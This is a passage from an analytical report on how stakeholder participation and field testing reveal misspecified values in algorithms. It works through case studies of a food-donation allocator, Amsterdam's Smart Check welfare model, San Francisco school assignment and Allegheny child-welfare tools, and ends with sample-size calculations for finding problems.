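The two methods produced different priorities for one staff member. Her written rules favoured recipients in poor areas, but when she compared pairs she thought about daily operations and gave more weight to travel time. She kept the learned model because she considered travel time and the date of the last donation most important in practice. A man from a recipient organisation kept his written rules, which predicted 76% of his answers, over a learned model that predicted 90%, because he thought policy should follow from principles. If a researcher had used only one method, the values recorded for each person would have depended on which method it was, and accuracy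 alone could not have shown which model that person would endorse.

Staff also learned that some of them had been favouring medium-sized organisations and others large ones. They had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied, and some gave recipients' needs equal weight. One staff member suspected that she had mostly heard from people who complained.

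This is the project's best evidence about value misspecification, since an algorithm based on the staff's assumption might have given short drives too much weight. But the six volunteers had answered an email invitation and may have been unusually committed. The discovery also came from interviews and modelling sessions, before anyone had used the algorithm to send out food, so it is evidence for consulting stakeholders, not for field testing.

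### How the models voted

For each donation, every model ranked all the possible recipients. The researchers combined the rankings with the Borda rule, which gives the last of $m$ options 0 points, the next one up 1, and so on up to $m-1$ for the first. All but one participant thought the weight of a vote should depend on the voter's role. On average they gave the staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Each of the three staff members therefore had about five times as much influence as each person from a recipient organisation.

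The table shows an invented vote on three pantries, in which everyone within a group agrees.

| Group and votes | Nearby pantry | Pantry halfway | Distant pantry in a poor area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, 46 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Recipient organisations, 24 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Volunteers, 19 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Donors, 11 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Points multiplied by votes | 103 | 111 | 86 |

The halfway pantry wins, although only the donors put it first. In the real project, too, the twelve recommendations shown to the dispatcher often included no group's first choice. A compromise like this makes sense when people differ over how far to drive, but it protects an essential need less well, because the rule counts only the order of the options, not how much worse one is than another.

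One volunteer was unhappy to see that staff gave little weight to poverty, income and food access, the factors that mattered most to her. She still called the algorithm fair because people had built it together, but she trusted the charity less.

### What changed in the allocations

The researchers ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its choices with those the dispatchers had made.

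| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Gini index (0 is perfectly equal, 100 is one recipient getting everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance driven | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm did better on every measure, but the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from participation. Picking recipients at random spread the food even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32. *WeBuildAI* partly attributes the uneven distribution to dispatchers remembering organisations they had used recently, so almost any program that considered every organisation would probably have helped. The researchers could have separated the two effects with little extra work by having the staff alone write a formula with the same eight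 factors and running it on the same donations.

Poverty and distance were also factors in the participants' models, so these results mainly confirm that the algorithm did what the participants had asked. Neither the models nor the evaluation included how quickly recipients could hand out food. As with $c$ in the earlier worked example, a value can be missing from both the target and the test even when affected people helped build the target.

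In 2019, Lee and colleagues had not yet deployed the system, though they planned to do so next. A simulation can send a small pantry twice as much food, but it cannot show that the pantry has nowhere to store it. The people who eat the food did not build models themselves, because the charity had no contact details for them and the researchers thought these recipients knew too little about how the charity worked. Staff of the recipient organisations represented them instead.

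All the participants said that the charity's openness and its inclusion of different groups made the algorithm seem fairer and more trustworthy. They said this to the researchers who had built it with them, and one donor said he thought it was fair because he had come to know and trust those researchers. That is a good reason for him to trust this algorithm, but it would not apply to a system built by strangers.

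### What the reviews count as success

Reviews of many projects could make up for the limits of a single case, but the projects have not measured the right things. In *The relationship between the living lab approach and successful implementation*, Zipfel, Horreh and colleagues (2022) examined 30 studies of health care innovations, 20 of which reported positive results. Of the 30 studies, 22 checked whether people found the innovation acceptable and 17 checked whether it was feasible, but only four looked at whether it lasted.

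These measures can miss value misspecification. In one Ethiopian project, the evidence of acceptability was that the health ministry had assigned full-time employees to it, which a ministry might also do for a programme that patients disliked. In another study, a team with middle and senior managers did better than one with only front-line staff, but managers can get a system adopted whether or not it serves the right values.

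The review also deals more with user involvement in general than with living labs. By its own coding, 25 of the 30 studies used co-creation, but only eight involved a real-life context, and six had both. It therefore offers moderate support for the idea that user involvement is associated with successful adoption, and much less for the idea that long trials in everyday settings are.

Nine of the studies had an experimental or quasi-experimental design, the kind most likely to include a comparison group, though Zipfel and colleagues don't say how many studies had one. Even a good comparison group may not isolate the effect of co-design. A trial can show that patients do better with a new app than with ordinary care without showing that the app is better than one designed by experts alone. Zipfel and colleagues ask for studies that compare living labs with settings that did not use the approach.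 One study in their review found that people accepted help with their illness from an AI-based virtual agent, which Zipfel and colleagues credit to co-design. To support that claim, researchers would need to compare the agent with one built without patients.

Zipfel and colleagues also cite an estimate that about two-thirds of all attempts to implement change fail. Comparing that estimate with the 20 successes out of 30 does not show that co-creation doubles the chance of success, because the two figures are not comparable. The size of any real difference is unknown. The 30 studies come only from peer-reviewed publications that reported on implementation, and teams whose project collapsed halfway have less reason to write one. "Acceptable" is also an easier standard to meet than lasting change.

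Evidence from outside health care has similar problems. *A roadmap for safe, regulation-compliant Living Labs for AI and digital health* cites a survey of 92 living labs in which user-centred and participatory approaches were associated with lower costs, faster launches and better quality, but it still describes the conclusive evidence as limited. Well-funded labs may find it easier both to involve users and to launch products on time. ENoLL's *The effectiveness of involving users in digital innovation* reports that an evaluation of living labs in Flanders, carried out by an independent assessor chosen by tender, found significant economic effects for participants. But a product can make money and still leave out what its users' families or neighbours care about.

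Most living labs have not been evaluated even this well. Martinelli, Canova and Bosisio (2025), in *Increasing Citizen Participation and Legitimacy*, searched ten databases and found 931 records after removing duplicates. Only 29 evaluated a living lab's effectiveness, and one of those was the review by Zipfel and colleagues, so the two reviews are not fully independent. Eighteen of the 29 used qualitative methods such as interviews and workshops, and 13 used quantitative methods, including eight that used both. Only one considered how long the effects lasted. The review's summary of methods does not separate out the studies with a comparison group.

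Müller (2026), in the systematic review *Living labs*, likewise concludes that systematic evaluations remain scarce. One explanation, from The Hague University of Applied Sciences, is that many labs are short collaborations within research projects. Such labs cannot record objections that users develop after the project ends.

### Recent AI projects in farming and care

Dutch "ELSA labs" examine the ethical, legal and societal aspects of AI during its development. They bring together researchers, businesses, policymakers and civil society organisations, according to *Smarter, fairer, greener* from Wageningen University & Research (WUR), which specialises in farming and food.

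WUR held an ELSA workshop on the Digital Future Farm, a "digital twin", or computer model of a farm that uses live data to help the farmer make decisions. agrifoodTEF's *Digital Future Farm* describes a system that connects these data to validated models, so some technical testing evidently came before the system was complete. A workshop can cover questions that such testing does not. For example, a farmer might accept the model's milk forecasts but not want the dairy that buys the milk to see them. But farmers could raise that objection after hearing the system described, without trying it on their land.

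The same applies to an AI-controlled harvester from the machinery company Oxbo. NXTGEN Hightech's *Responsible AI use in Autonomous Harvesting Machines* (2025) names the concerns Oxbo set out to investigate: transparency, data ownership, liability and farm jobs. Measuring how cleanly the machine picks a crop would address none of them. But a lawyer and a union official could have listed these concerns without a field test, so the list is weak evidence that field testing finds values that other methods miss. Once someone has identified such concerns, developers can also check for them routinely, and van Hilten (2024) presents an assessment tool for doing this with AI in farming and food.

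Five living labs in Central Europe have tested precision farming technology with small businesses. *Joint Report Resuming the 5 Experiences in Living Labs and Relative Results* (2026) covers the technologies, results and difficulties. It was written by the project itself, Agri Digital Growth, which exists to help farms and food businesses go digital. A farmer who tries a sensor for a season and decides it isn't worth the trouble may have discovered that the system serves the wrong goal, but organisers who want farms to adopt sensors could easily record that decision as a training problem.

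For *Managing responsible innovation in European healthcare living labs*, Barat-Auleda, Moyà-Köhler and Domènech mapped 89 labs and conducted 16 interviews. They found that labs treat the principles of responsible innovation as a flexible guide rather than a fixed framework. This helps a lab respond to unexpected concerns but makes it harder for outsiders to say that the lab has missed one. *Building the bridge as you cross it* is a process evaluation of a living lab in Swedish primary care, so it is mainly about how the clinics put the lab into practice.

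Elmqvist and colleagues illustrate their framework with five cases of participatory AI, including some in schools, farming and manufacturing. Because the cases are illustrations, they are more useful for showing how participation can work than for estimating how often it does. The pilot of Amsterdam's welfare algorithm is more informative about the order of testing because it followed work on development data.

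Many people who report on living labs also run them or take part in them. For instance, *The transformative potential of living labs* (Westerink, 2026) examines three labs through collective self-assessment. Insiders know about quarrels and compromises that an outside evaluator might never hear of. But they also have funders to satisfy and colleagues they would rather not embarrass, and they are poorly placed to notice a value the whole group has overlooked.

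### A study that could settle the question

Researchers would need to test separately whether participation produces a better goal and whether field testing finds more faults in an existing goal.

To compare goals, a team could build two versions of one system from the same data, one with a target set by experts and the other with a target set by affected people, and randomly assign each version to half of a group of similar clinics or charities. The team should also measure outcomes that neither target includes, such as wasted food or missed shifts, because each version will tend to look good by its own standard. Alatas and colleagues did something close to this in Indonesia when they randomly assigned neighbourhoods to a formula or to a villagers' meeting.

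For the test, researchers could take a system that has already passed its laboratory evaluation and assign comparable sites to the four kinds of testing described at the start: a laboratory or a field setting, with or without people who have a stake. Each team would get the same budget and submit its list of faults before seeing anyone else's. Suppose the teams find these average numbers of confirmed value problems:

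| | Without a personal stake | With a personal stake |
|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory** | 5 | 11 |
| **Field** | 9 | 18 |

The stake alone adds six problems and the setting alone adds four. Together they add 13, so three come from the combination:

$$18 - 11 - 9 + 5 = 3$$

If real results looked like this, a developer who could make only one change would do better to bring affected people into the laboratory. If the last figure were 30 instead, most of the benefit would come from having affected people test the system in their own lives.

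A separate group of affected people could decide which reported problems are real, using descriptions that don't reveal which team found each one. They should first hear any facts that the original testers lacked. They should also rate how serious each problem is, because missing one dangerous problem can matter more than missing ten minor ones. All four teams might still miss the same value, so the researchers should return a year later and ask users and other affected people what has gone wrong since.

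The researchers should register the study in advance and publish the results even if the field teams find nothing new. They would also have to fix any dangerous fault at every site as soon as one team reported it, which could stop the other teams from finding it themselves. Recording the date of each discovery would at least show which kind of test found the fault first.

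## Amsterdam's welfare algorithm and other public systems

The city of Amsterdam tested a welfare algorithm called Smart Check in several of these ways, though one after another and not at comparable sites, and each step revealed a different problem. The city first presented the algorithm to a council of benefit recipients and advocates, then tried it on real applications without consequences for the applicants, and finally used it on new applications with real consequences.

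### What Smart Check did

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and refers it to the investigations department if something looks wrong. Investigators can request bank statements, summon the applicant and visit their home unannounced, and payments may be delayed in the meantime. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, an algorithm to take over the first check. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of cases, and show less bias than its caseworkers.

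The model used 15 features of an application, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file, but not gender or nationality. It combined the features into a risk score and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee then checked whether a flagged application needed investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the final decision.

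The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations which applications city staff had considered worth investigating. That label is a proxy because it records investigators' judgments, not simply what applicants had done. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analysed the model with the city's cooperation, notes that the city admitted the label was open to interpretation. The training cases were also unusual, since more than half carried the label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population.

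### Four ways to measure unfair suspicion

A model can be wrong equally often for two groups by one measure and unequally often by another. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the city's first version of Smart Check:

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Flagged applicants, out of the whole group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged applicants, out of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
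| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged applicants, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged applicants, out of those the model flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but Dutch applicants on the last, since a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share. It reasoned that an investigation without good cause harms the person investigated, and it wanted to spread that harm evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the efficiency of the model's predictions.

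This choice has a consequence that is easy to miss. If $p$ is the share of a group whose applications do need investigation, then

$$\text{false positive share} = \text{false positive rate} \times (1-p)$$

The figures in the table imply that $p$ was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. If the city had brought both false positive shares to exactly 15%, the false positive rate would have been about 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch applicants. A non-Dutch applicant whose paperwork was in order would still have been about a third more likely to be wrongly flagged than a Dutch applicant in the same position. The two groups would be equal on the city's measure, but someone who has done nothing wrong might reasonably prefer the false positive rate, and more data would not settle which measure is right.

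### The council's advice

In autumn 2021 the Smart Check team presented its plan to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 people, including benefit recipients and advocates, who advised the city on welfare. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop the project. The city's account on openresearch.amsterdam lists three grounds. The council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of possible fraud. It thought that processing so much personal data to find a small percentage of irregularities was disproportionate. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

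The advice did not bind the city, which removed age and other potentially discriminatory variables and carried on.

Removing a variable could answer part of the first objection, but the second is harder to answer by redesign. The council wrote in its letter that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, or 30 out of every 1,000. If a model wrongly flagged 10% of the other 970 (an invented rate), 97 people would come under suspicion so that the city could find at most 30 frauds. The city was also looking for honest mistakes, which the 3% may not include. A better model would wrongly flag fewer people, but even a perfect one would have to process the data of all 1,000 applicants to find the 30, and the council could still think that was wrong. This objection is to the system's purpose rather than its accuracy.

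Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed. He thought its members were too emotional about the benefits system and afraid of another scandal. In the earlier scandal, the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud after using an algorithm to create risk profiles.

Caseworkers are biased too, so rejecting the algorithm does not get rid of discrimination. When journalists raised this with Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, she replied that the council had always said so. She would have preferred the city to deal with the cost of living, the paperwork that recipients face and its distrust of them. This is one member's view, given after the project had ended, but it suggests that she disagreed with the city about what the system was for.

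People who don't depend on welfare can also raise this kind of objection. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Such an algorithm could use much the same data as the one the city built.

### A trial without consequences

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the model on applications from the previous year. Experts then reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

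The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which governments rarely do before introducing an algorithm. Unlike the algorithm, the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

Both results depend on the experts who decided which flags were wrong. If they found fault more readily with migrants' applications, they would have confirmed more of the flags on migrants and undercounted the wrongful ones. The model's bias against migrants could then have been larger than the trial showed, and the caseworkers' bias against Dutch nationals could have been smaller.

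To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators considered 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 45 of 100 Western applicants worth investigating. A model trained on these data can learn to treat anything associated with a non-Western nationality as suspicious. To prevent this, analysts can give each of the 60 non-Western applicants a weight of 0.875 and each of the other 40 a weight of about 1.19. They give each of the 45 Western applicants a weight of about 1.17 and each of the other 55 about 0.86. In both groups, 52.5% of the weighted cases are then labelled worth investigating, so nationality no longer predicts the label.

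Reweighting made the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal. The city did not try to correct other biases, and Lighthouse Reports found that some gaps widened. The difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and that gap grew too. De Zwart warned that the model might now be fair to migrants on average but still unfair to migrant women. However, the model had passed the city's test, and internal testing suggested it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

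### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation, so the model's mistakes could harm people.

According to Lighthouse Reports, the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations, although the city had built it to reduce them. The applications it flagged were hardly more likely to need investigation than those flagged under the old process.

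Lighthouse Reports thinks the 0.56 threshold was too low, because far fewer applications needed investigation in practice than in the training data. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but the low one does not explain why the bias changed direction. The reweighting might have overcorrected for nationality, but it did not target gender, so it is a less obvious explanation of the result for women.

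In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. De Koning and others had wanted about another year of testing, but he conceded that the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed to end the project the following April. Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose decisions the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals.

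### Two accounts of the same pilot

The city's account of the pilot is more favourable than the journalists':

| | openresearch.amsterdam | Lighthouse Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | April to August 2023 | June to August 2023 |
| Performance | Apparently better than the old method | Hardly better at finding applications that needed investigation |
| Number of people affected | Fewer false positives | More investigations |
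| Bias | Inconclusive | Against women and Dutch nationals |

The dates may be compatible. The pilot began with a limited set of applicants, and Lighthouse Reports says the model checked all incoming applications from June, so Lighthouse Reports may be counting only the months from then on. The Algorithm Register gives a third set of dates, April to July.

The disagreement about performance matters more, and it is hard to resolve because the sources also differ on how the pilot worked. The Pulitzer Center says that a human reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, any comparison between the pilot and the old process involves different applicants in different months. This weakens both the city's claim that the model did better and Lighthouse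 Reports' finding that it did hardly any better.

The two accounts may differ on bias mainly because they use different standards of certainty. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be 12.2%, and a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in six, so "inconclusive" would be a fair description. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the same relative gap would arise by chance only about one time in 200. The published accounts do not give the rate for men in their text, so a reader cannot tell which case is closer.

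Lighthouse Reports deserves somewhat more weight because it published its code and the totals behind its analysis, while openresearch.amsterdam gives no figures for the pilot. But Lighthouse's analysis was not fully independent, because data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records. The city instead ran the journalists' tests itself and returned the totals. The city also could not reproduce all of its own earlier results.

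The Algorithm Register still includes the city's pre-pilot claim that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry lists Smart Check as out of use but omits the pilot's findings.

### What each test could find

The council needed only a clear presentation and time to deliberate to raise its objection, not a field trial. The city's analysts could find the reversed bias by counting flags and checking which were justified, without asking any applicants.

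Neither method could easily have replaced the other. Van der Vliet was not surprised when the pilot failed. The council had expected discrimination, but it had not predicted that the model would wrongly flag Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, or women more often than men. Even if the pilot had shown no bias, the city would still have been processing every applicant's data to look for a few irregularities, which the council considered disproportionate.

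openresearch.amsterdam says that citizen participation played a crucial role, and the council's advice did change the model's variables. It is less clear that the advice helped to end the project. Groot Wassink's stated reason was the risk of discrimination, which the pilot had not ruled out, and he stopped the project 20 months after the council had told the city to.

The case also cannot show what affected people would have noticed during the live pilot, because the Participation Council had stopped working with the project by then. They might have questioned the measure itself, since the false positive share counts only wrongful flags. If an investigator comes to a woman's home unannounced and finds that she forgot to declare a small loan from her sister, the flag counts as correct, but she may still feel that the city treated her like a criminal over a minor mistake. Amsterdam has since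 abolished the Participation Council, after an evaluation found that the arrangement was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024).

### School places in San Francisco

San Francisco's school assignment system did well by its own measure while the school district moved further from its main aim. Since 2011, families have ranked as many schools as they like, and a matching algorithm has given them places at the schools they ranked highest, as far as capacity and certain priorities allow. The district wanted to reduce racial isolation, give children equal access to good schools and make the process transparent. By December 2018 segregation had increased, and the school board voted to design a new system.

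*Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi, 2021) examined the records of 4,594 children who applied for kindergarten in 2017. Children from the neighbourhoods with the lowest test scores had priority, and 96% of them got their first choice, compared with 58% of other children. By the algorithm's measure, the system served them very well. But on average they enrolled in schools where 45.0% of third graders met the state's standard in English, while other children's schools averaged 57.2%. The priority did help, since schools in their own neighbourhoods averaged only 31.6%.

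The algorithm treats a family's ranking as what the family wants, but families can only rank schools they know about and can reach. One parent said a counsellor had suggested a school three blocks uphill. The family had no car, and the child, who was about to start kindergarten, had special needs. Another parent compared touring schools to a full-time job. Just as people who are used to having little may not ask for more, families may rank schools according to their constraints, and a system that satisfies those rankings perfectly will reproduce the constraints.

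Records were enough to reveal the gap between schools, as they were for the hospital algorithm that predicted costs. Robertson and colleagues' interviews suggested reasons for the gap, but their sample was poorly suited to explaining the choices of families with priority. They interviewed 13 parents recruited through online parenting groups. Of the 12 who gave details about themselves, all had someone with a university degree in their household, only one reported a low income, and none identified as Black. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot say why the families with priority chose as they did.

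They also note that an assignment algorithm cannot meet the aim of someone who wants every neighbourhood to have a good school, so that no child has to travel to one. Better matching would not help, because that person objects to moving children instead of resources. Robertson and colleagues argue that designers should accept refusal as a legitimate response to a technology.

The district has since used simulations to try to choose a replacement. Researchers who had worked with the district since 2019 published their results in November 2026. According to the abstract, reproduced in *School choice in San Francisco* (Roth, 2026), several policies could reduce segregation, but none was best in every respect. For example, dividing the city into zones reduces families' choice, while a citywide system could integrate schools more but would make it harder for families to predict where their child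 will go.

The simulations could estimate these drawbacks but could not show which one the city should accept. The board adopted a zone plan in 2020, but in October 2026 it voted 5–2 for a system based on neighbourhood schools instead. Maxwell (2026) reports in *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice* that parents had shown more support for an alternative that kept more choice. The school district plans a final vote in April 2027 and a start in the 2028–29 school year (SFUSD, 2026). Until then, San Francisco will keep using the kind of lottery that the board voted to replace in 2018.

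### Asking families about child welfare scores

Whether people object to a system's purpose can depend on what the sponsor asks them. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a predictive model since 2016 to help staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, by the county's Department of Human Services, describes community engagement and an ethical review before the launch. For a later programme, Hello Baby, the county planned to use data to find families and offer them support. From 2017 it discussed the plan with families, service providers, judges and civil rights groups.

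Allegheny County DHS's *Community Engagement* (2020) lists five themes from these discussions. People wanted services that could adapt as needs changed, an alliance with families instead of a hierarchy, fewer separate services for each family, honest promises, and staff who could build trust. The county says it incorporated all the input. It had asked how comfortable people were with the use of their data, but none of the five themes is about whether the county should make predictions about families at all. Perhaps nobody objected to the predictions, or perhaps some people did and their objections were left out of a summary of common themes.

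For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) held seven online workshops independently of any agency. The 35 participants were mostly caseworkers and parents who had been through the child welfare system. Of the 32 who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current predictive models would lead to better outcomes, five agreed and eight were neutral.

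Some participants suggested using the data to evaluate agencies and caseworkers instead of families. The head of a private child welfare agency said that if a family had had six open cases, the system had failed to help it six times. On this view, a record that the model uses as a sign of a dangerous family is evidence about the agency. Participants also suggested spending the money on families directly. Several liked the idea of using predictions to offer help, which is roughly what Hello Baby does, but others feared that more contact with services would lead to more reports against parents.

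An earlier study by Brown and colleagues, conducted with a child welfare agency, asked participants about specific design choices. Those participants also worried about the wider system, but Stapleton and colleagues report that theirs were more critical. This may be because the two studies asked different questions or because they recruited different people. Stapleton and colleagues recruited through their contacts and an organisation for affected parents. They spoke to few former foster children and nobody under 18. Someone who suffered abuse as a child because an agency ignored a report might worry more about missed cases than about needless investigations. Researchers could test the two explanations by recruiting one group and asking a random half how to design the model and the other half whether to have one.

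Affected people's predictions about a system also need to be checked against how it is used. Some workers in the workshops feared being blamed if they disagreed with a score, which could push them to follow it. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, examined transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found little sign of such pressure. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle, and they were unlikely to change a decision to match the score. They explained that the algorithm relied too much on a family's history and had no information about its present circumstances. If caseworkers elsewhere behave the same way, tests of a model's accuracy will overstate both the good and the harm it does to families.

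## How many participants are needed, and which ones

Stapleton and colleagues' workshops on child welfare included few former foster children and nobody under 18. How much this matters depends on the workshops' purpose. One participant who has experienced a problem and will report it is enough to reveal the problem, but judging how common it is, or how much weight it should get against other concerns, requires participants who resemble everyone the system affects.

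### The chance of discovering a problem

Suppose a city offers a chatbot that answers questions about benefits and keeps every conversation on the user's phone. Most people find this convenient, but it is dangerous for a woman whose violent partner reads her phone. Suppose also that people in her position make up 2% of those affected, and that each of them who joins a test has a 30% chance of meeting the problem and reporting it. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

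Let $s$ be the group's share of participants, $p$ the chance that a member meets and reports the problem, and $n$ the number of participants. Each participant is a member who reports the problem with probability $sp$, so all $n$ of them fail to report it with probability $(1-sp)^n$. The chance that at least one person reports it is

$$1-(1-sp)^n$$

In a random sample, $sp$ is $0.02 \times 0.3 = 0.006$. If the city recruits only from the group, $s$ is 1 and $sp$ is 0.3.

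| Participants | Chance of discovery, random sample | Chance of discovery, group members only |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 83% |
| 9 | 5% | 96% |
| 15 | 9% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 45% | almost 100% |
| 498 | 95% | almost 100% |

Fifteen random participants will probably miss the problem, mainly because there is a 74% chance that none of them belongs to the group. For a 95% chance of finding it, the city would need 498 random participants, or only nine if it recruited them all from the group.

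To recruit those nine, the city has to suspect that women with violent partners might have trouble with the chatbot, though it doesn't have to know what the trouble is. It could recruit nine people from each of ten groups that designers tend to overlook, which would take only 90 people. But if nobody thinks of the right group, the city would again need hundreds of participants.

### Where "five users" came from

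The formula comes from usability research, where Nielsen and Landauer (1993) used it in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* without a separate term for the group's share. If an interface has $N$ problems and one tester finds the average problem with probability $\lambda$, then $i$ testers find $N(1-(1-\lambda)^i)$ of them. They fitted this formula to 11 studies, five with users and six in which evaluators inspected an interface. The average $\lambda$ was 0.31. With that value, five people would find about 84% of the problems.

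Nielsen and Landauer estimated that the best number of test users for a medium-large project was 15, though many practitioners concluded that five are enough. Their $\lambda$, the average proportion of problems that one user finds, ranged from 0.12 to 0.58. At 0.12, five users find only 47% of the problems. The 0.12 value came from a package of office software, where 15 users had 145 problems, 76 of which occurred for only one user each.

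Later studies gave more reasons for caution. SIGCHI Bulletin (2001) describes a test by Jared Spool and his colleagues in which 18 users found less than half of a website's predicted problems. *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003) compared random sets of people drawn from 60 who had tested a system. Some sets of five found 99% of the problems and others only 55%. The worst set of ten found 80%, and the worst set of 20 found 95%. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* points out that five users find 85% of problems only when those problems affect at least 31% of users. In the city's example, the problem would come up for 0.6% of randomly chosen participants.

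Nielsen and Landauer also show how to estimate what a test has missed. Suppose one tester finds four problems on average and two testers together find seven different ones. Then $\lambda$ is $2 - 7/4 = 0.25$, and the total number of problems is about $4/0.25 = 16$. Such estimates vary widely when they are based on two or three testers, and they cover only the problems that people like the testers can meet. If every tester reads well, new problems may stop appearing after 20 people and the test may look complete by this estimate, although nobody has found the problems of people who cannot read.

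### When nine people are too few

The formula assumes that participants are independent. Suppose all nine women come from the same shelter and talk about the chatbot before the city asks them. In the extreme case they all give the same answers, and the chance of discovery falls from 96% to 30%, the same as with one participant. They have also found help already, so they may not have the same trouble with the chatbot as women who still live with a violent partner. The city would do better to recruit a few people through each of several organisations and ask them separately first.

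The formula also overestimates how many problems people will find if $p$ varies from problem to problem. Differences between members in their chance of finding a given problem average out if the city picks members at random. But suppose $p$ is 0.5 for half of the group's problems and 0.1 for the other half. The average is still 0.3, so the formula predicts that nine people will find 96% of the problems. They would actually find nearly all of the first half but only 61% of the second, or about 81% overall.

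Nielsen and Landauer cite evidence that severe usability problems are easier to find than minor ones. That may not hold for problems of value, because a woman who fears her partner has good reason to keep a severe problem to herself. If half of the women who meet the problem don't report it, $p$ falls to 0.15 and the city needs 19 group members instead of nine. If they all stay silent, whether from fear of the city or of each other, adding more members will not reveal the problem.

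MeasuringU adds that the calculation works only if testers are the same kind of user, do the same tasks, and do not explore freely. In a field test, people pursue their own purposes, so $p$ depends on what they happen to do. The formula is then only a rough guide to how many people to recruit, and is mostly useful as a warning against small random samples.

### What the nine cannot tell the city

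Suppose three of the nine women report the problem. The city chose to recruit only from their group, so this rate can't be applied to everyone affected. It is a poor estimate even for that group, since three out of nine is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 70%.

A random sample can supply the missing figure. If about six people in a random sample of 1,000 report the problem, the city can estimate that it affects between 0.2% and 1.3% of everyone affected by the system. The sample also includes people outside the group, and once somebody has described the problem, the city can ask them whether they would give up their saved conversations to solve it. Some AI companies survey national samples, which are better for answering questions like these than for finding problems nobody has thought of.

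The city could also do both jobs with one sample by recruiting extra people from the group and correcting for it afterwards. Say it picks 50 group members and 450 others at random, and asks whether the chatbot should delete conversations automatically. If 30 of the 50 and 45 of the 450 say yes, the raw result is 15% in favour. But the group makes up 10% of the sample and only 2% of the people affected. The corrected figure is

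$$0.02 \times 60\% + 0.98 \times 10\% = 11\%$$

This requires a reliable figure for the group's size, which is hard to get for people who hide their situation.

Even a perfect sample cannot determine how much the problem should count. Those 11% would lose a vote, because deletion would take a convenience from most people and give them nothing in return. But the women who want deletion may be at risk of violence. The random sample shows how many people would lose the convenience and how much they would mind, and the targeted sample shows how bad the problem is for those who have it, but someone still has to weigh one against the other.

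### Who comes when anyone can come

People who respond to an open invitation choose themselves, so they are neither a random sample nor a well-targeted one. The best evidence on this comes from local politics. *Who Participates in Local Government?* (Einstein, Palmer and Glick, 2019) covers planning and zoning meetings about new housing held in 97 cities and towns around Boston from 2015 to 2017. Massachusetts requires detailed minutes, and most of these places record every speaker's name and address, so the researchers could match thousands of speakers to the state's voter file.

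Speakers were more likely than other residents to be older, male, homeowners, long-term residents and regular voters in local elections. Sisson, a journalist, reports from the same team's research that about 95% of those attending were white, in an area that was 80% white. He also reports that 63% opposed the new housing, 15% supported it and the rest were neutral. The differences largely remained when local governments in the area moved their meetings online, so a more convenient format is unlikely to be enough to make participants representative.

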